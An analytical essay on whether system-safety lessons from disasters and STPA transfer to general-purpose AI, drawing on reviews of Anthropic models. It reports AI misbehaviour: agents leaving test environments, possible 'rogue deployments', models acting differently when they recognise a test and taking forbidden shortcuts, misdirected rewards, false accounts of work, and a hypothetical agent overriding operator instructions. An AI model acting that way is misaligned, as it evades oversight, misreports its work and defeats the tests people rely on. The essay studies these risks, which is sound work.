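| Poor risk perception | Challenger | Companies treat benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Managers reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers can't veto a launch |
| Permanent rush cultures | Chernobyl | Companies see themselves as in a race and release unfinished products |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research into harms |
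| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and on certifying the model |
| Kick the can | Uber's 2018 crash | Companies make a "human in the loop" responsible for errors |

Most of these lessons concern organisations, which is the best reason to expect them to carry over. In an internal test, staff at Silicon Valley Bank found that a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of its bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. Managers at an AI company could also respond to an unwelcome test result by changing the test's assumptions, whatever kind of software they sell.

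But Kroll and colleagues started from disasters and looked for these factors in them. Many organisations rush their work or discourage bad news without causing a disaster, so the list shows what to watch for but not how much each factor raises the risk.

The argument that safety lessons carry over to AI predates today's models. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applied seven lessons from Leveson's 2011 book to AI. One of his examples was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly by using a system that scored people for risk. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes.

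In Dobbe's analysis, the authorities' process model left out what a false accusation would do to a family. If they had considered this, they could have required a proper way to challenge the result. Officials with a paper checklist could have caused the same harm more slowly, so the scandal is better evidence about organisations than about AI. Dobbe warned that it would be "naive" to think system safety methods apply straightforwardly to AI, but he thought they might help people decide whether to use it at all.

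### Two lessons tested

Poor risk perception is the easier of the two lessons to document. Kroll and colleagues cite a model that helped American hospitals choose which patients should receive extra care. It used the cost of each patient's past treatment to measure how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients with equivalent conditions because of unequal access to care, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. This is the kind of requirements error that Leveson describes.

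Anthropic's reports on its own models allow a test with general-purpose AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of them:

- In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that does AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence.
- In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.
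- In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

AI agents have sometimes left their test environments, so experience supported the higher rating in September. In all three cases, later evidence or outside reviewers made Anthropic's earlier assessment look too confident, which fits the lesson. However, Anthropic let outsiders examine its reasoning and published a less favourable rating, which is the opposite of concealment. METR also agreed with the main conclusion of the August report. These cases support the claim that a company can underestimate its own risks, but three assessments of one company can't show that the whole industry does so systematically.

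The evidence is weaker for a permanent rush culture, in which people make up for delays by cutting safety work. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the submarine USS Scorpion, which the US Navy returned to service early by leaving safety-critical work out of its overhaul. It later sank, but investigators never established exactly why.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Companies in a race might well behave like this, because any company that slows down alone could lose its position.

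But a company can work faster without having a rush culture. METR attributes most of the acceleration to help from AI, which can speed up the work without anyone dropping a safety check, and Anthropic was still publishing long accounts of its safety tests. Evidence of a rush culture would be something like a company shortening its tests to meet a release date.

### Can STPA find the ways people lose control of AI?

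Because STAMP treats accidents as failures of control, it is a natural starting point for studying how people might lose control of AI. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used it to classify the possible causes. They worked as follows:

1. They drew a simple control loop. People oversee a system that contains an AI, receive information about it, and can change it or shut it down.
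2. They took each part of the loop in turn and asked how an advanced AI could cause control to fail there.
3. They linked each failure to a property of AI, such as its speed or a difference between its aims and those its designers intended.
4. They collected the results in a table of prompts, which analysts can use in the last step of STPA.

Many of the prompts would be familiar to a safety engineer. People may see that they should switch a system off but depend on it too much to do so. Regulators may relax a rule because no accident has happened yet. Operators may overestimate or underestimate what the AI can do. Other prompts are more specific to AI, such as one about a model whose real aims differ from those its tests seemed to show.

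The paper applies the table to a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag possible bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is an unidentified plot. One unsafe action by the human operators would be keeping an inadequate agent in service.

In one of the scenarios, the operators update the agent by adding a word it should look for. This unexpectedly changes how it judges other conversations, so it detects fewer plots overall. Waymo had a similar problem when a software update made an older feature hazardous near school buses.

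In another scenario, the agent disobeys for a good reason. The operators tell it to flag every message that contains a certain term, but it predicts that this would swamp the staff with false alarms, so it leaves the term out. The operators notice and force it to comply, which makes the system more dangerous. Human workers also depart from procedures because they understand the job better than the people who wrote them. An investigator would have to ask why the agent's decision made sense, as investigators using CAST ask about people.

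Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one simple loop, and only the period when the system is in use. They also acknowledge leaving out groups of interacting agents, AI that improves itself, and AI that helps the human controller, and not comparing their framework with others. They describe the framework as "straightforward to apply", but they were applying their own design to an imaginary example. The study shows that STPA can organise known worries about AI, but not that it finds dangers other methods miss.

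They leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people. They point out that a chief executive already controls an organisation of thousands, which can do far more than any one person, but an AI may act much faster than an organisation and deceive people on a larger scale. They suggest that if no workable control structure exists for some future system, the analysis could still show designers that they should not build it.

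### What is different about general-purpose AI?

STPA begins with the losses and hazards of a particular system, but no engineer could list all the hazards of a general-purpose model, because it has so many possible uses. Anthropic says that during testing, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped engineers with software migrations, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in black hole physics.

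In Bloomfield and Rushby's eight-step account of the usual process, machine learning makes two steps difficult, specifying how the system works and verifying that it works that way, because nobody fully understands how a trained model reaches its answers. General-purpose models also make the first five steps difficult, because their developers can't describe the environment, set requirements, analyse hazards, write safety requirements or validate them without knowing how the model will be used. The final step, the assurance case, depends on the other seven.

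Defenders of the old methods reply that companies building a model into a product can do the missing steps. Aviation has long worked this way. The US regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it approves software only as part of a particular aircraft. Likewise, the maker of an electric motor doesn't need to know whether it will drive a crane or a lift, as long as the crane and lift makers analyse their own machines.

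This is a good answer for a medical chatbot, but not for a personal agent that can read a user's email, browse the web and spend money. The user decides each day what to connect the agent to and what to ask it to do, so no engineer analyses that particular combination.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. He thinks simpler models built for the job would be more sensible in many safety-critical settings. That is sound advice for a reactor shutdown system, but it goes too far as a general claim, because Dobbe also argues that a system can be safe even if one of its components is unreliable. His example is AI weather forecasts in aviation, which can be wrong without endangering a flight because pilots get new measurements and know how to respond. A general-purpose model could work in a similar arrangement.

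A second difference is that a model may pursue aims nobody specified. Barrett and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In the first, developers reward the wrong thing. For example, a company might train a customer-service agent to resolve complaints and count a complaint as resolved when the customer stops writing. Training could then favour an agent that frustrates customers until they give up. In the second, the reward is correct, but the model learns a different aim that produces the rewarded behaviour during training, and it may behave differently once conditions change.

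The customer-service agent's failure is a new form of requirements error, because its developers specified the wrong goal. The second kind of failure has no close equivalent in conventional software, because nobody specified anything incorrectly. Older safety methods also assume that a machine has no reason to resist correction. The braking software in the Warsaw accident blocked the pilots' command, but it had no goal of its own to protect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), however, concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

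A third difference is that an AI model, unlike a pressure switch, may behave differently when it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during behavioural tests. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figures for three other recent Claude models were 36%, 35% and 32%.

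These percentages don't indicate whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of either. A small outside experiment gives a first idea. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut:

| Model | Took a shortcut | Took a shortcut when told it was being tested |
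|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It covers one artificial task, and telling a model about a test is different from leaving it to guess. But if the result holds more widely, developers whose tests were easy to recognise would find that a model took shortcuts 7% of the time when the rate in ordinary use was 34%. Running more tests would only make their estimate of the 7% more precise. This is worse than the problem Butler and Finelli described, in which engineers needed an impractical number of tests but could trust the ones they ran.

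In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars could recognise an emissions test and reduced their pollution to pass it. Engineers had deliberately programmed the cars to do this, but an AI model could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone programming it to. Researchers exposed the cars' behaviour by measuring their emissions on ordinary roads, and checking behaviour in ordinary use is useful for AI models too.

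### Is extreme risk a subject for safety engineering?

Kroll and colleagues reject framing AI safety around the view, held by many people who worry about misaligned AI, that it could kill everyone or permanently take power away from people. They do not accept that AI is a disaster in itself, and they think focusing on hypothetical future inventions draws attention away from how real systems harm people now, especially people who are already disadvantaged. They also think the researchers who focus on these risks have settled on a narrow set of technical solutions and ignore what safety science has learned.

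Bloomfield and Rushby make a milder version of this complaint. They think the safety commitments that governments and AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 focus too narrowly on existential risks from malicious users. A merely "good enough" AI could put people out of work, do their jobs badly and fill the world with mediocre information, even if nobody misused it.

Researchers who take extreme risk seriously reply that the danger may be close. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the recent acceleration at Anthropic is self-reinforcing, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, within a year. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), expects such a rapid transition to go badly and probably kill everyone. He allows that the estimates could be wrong,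 progress could meet an obstacle, or the companies could stop.

Kroll and colleagues' rejection is hard to reconcile with their own field, because hazard analysis is meant to find losses before they happen. They also list "limited imagination around what could go wrong" as a cause of disasters. STPA does not exclude human extinction, since Barrett and colleagues include it among the losses from which an analysis could start.

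Their objection is stronger against vague scenarios. Analysts can study an agent that has access to a company's research computers, because they can diagram who controls it and what it can do, but they can do little with a story in which an unspecified superintelligence escapes. Simple extrapolation is also poor evidence, because a trend that has doubled its speed once may not do so again. But even a small chance of extinction would be a good reason to investigate, and researchers can do that without ignoring present harms. Mowshowitz's suggestion that companies could stop is also about organisations and incentives, which Kroll and colleagues want AI safety researchers to take seriously.

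### Is there time to learn?

Airlines became safer partly because investigators had time to learn from each accident before the aircraft involved became obsolete. METR's estimate of how Anthropic's recent progress compares with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 raises the question of whether AI companies will have that time. The estimate appears in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

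The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

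Reviews already take longer than the interval between models. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. METR's assessment took about 77 days, and its review of the mid-July models appeared 113 days after the date it covered. The American investigation of the JetBlue A320 was still open after about ten months. At one release every 69 days, Anthropic would release four new versions in that time.

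AI companies can, however, learn about rare faults much faster than airlines. In the earlier example of 100 new airliners with a fault that causes one crash in 5 million flights, the first crash would happen after 25 years on average. If people give an AI model 100 million tasks a day, a fault that appears once in 5 million tasks will appear about 20 times on the first day.

People can learn from a fault only if somebody notices it. A user may never discover that an agent gave a false account of its work, whereas an airliner crash is obvious. Gaining experience quickly also doesn't protect against a loss from which people can't recover, because nobody would be able to correct the design after the first one.

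Competition makes it harder for companies to learn from one another. When an airliner crashes, investigators publish their findings, so other airlines can use them to protect their own passengers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help other developers build AI faster. That concern is reasonable if faster development is itself dangerous, but the redactions also keep outsiders from checking the conclusion.

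### Sorting the lessons

The lessons about people and organisations transfer best, while those that depend on a fixed design or a written rule transfer worst.

| Lesson | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the whole system as well as its components | Directly | The same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another |
| Let people who find problems delay a release | Directly | AI companies face the same pressures as other companies |
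| Don't expect a person to catch rare errors without time, practice and information | Directly | Human attention has the same limits whatever the person is supervising |
| Repeat the safety analysis when a component gets a new use | Directly | A good record at one task is weak evidence about another |
| Search for hazards with STPA | With changes | Analysts need a specific use, and must consider aims that nobody intended |
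| Rely on tests before release | With changes | A model may behave differently in a test, so developers also need evidence from ordinary use |
| Add a simple guard | With changes | A guard needs a limit that a simple device can measure |
| Trace every requirement to the code that meets it | No | A trained model has no separate piece of code for each requirement |
| Multiply failure rates as if backups were independent | No | Copies of one model share its flaws |
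| Wait for the first accident, then correct the design | No, for the worst losses | There may be no second chance |

Software companies already have a method for letting engineers delay a release. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime they will accept. If a service has to work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, the engineers can hold back new features until it is stable again. Managers can still overrule them, but they have to justify doing so.

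An AI company could set a similar limit on serious incidents. It would probably work less well, because harm to outsiders, unlike downtime, is often hard to count and often costs the company nothing. Kroll and colleagues accept that regulation may be necessary where a company's interests conflict with safety.

Guards will work for some agents but not others. If a business uses an agent to buy office supplies, a separate program can limit its spending to $500 a day without understanding how the agent works. No program that simple can tell whether legal advice is sound. Narrow permissions also give a general-purpose model a more bounded task. An analyst could do a useful STPA on the purchasing agent, even though nobody could do one for every possible use of the model inside it.
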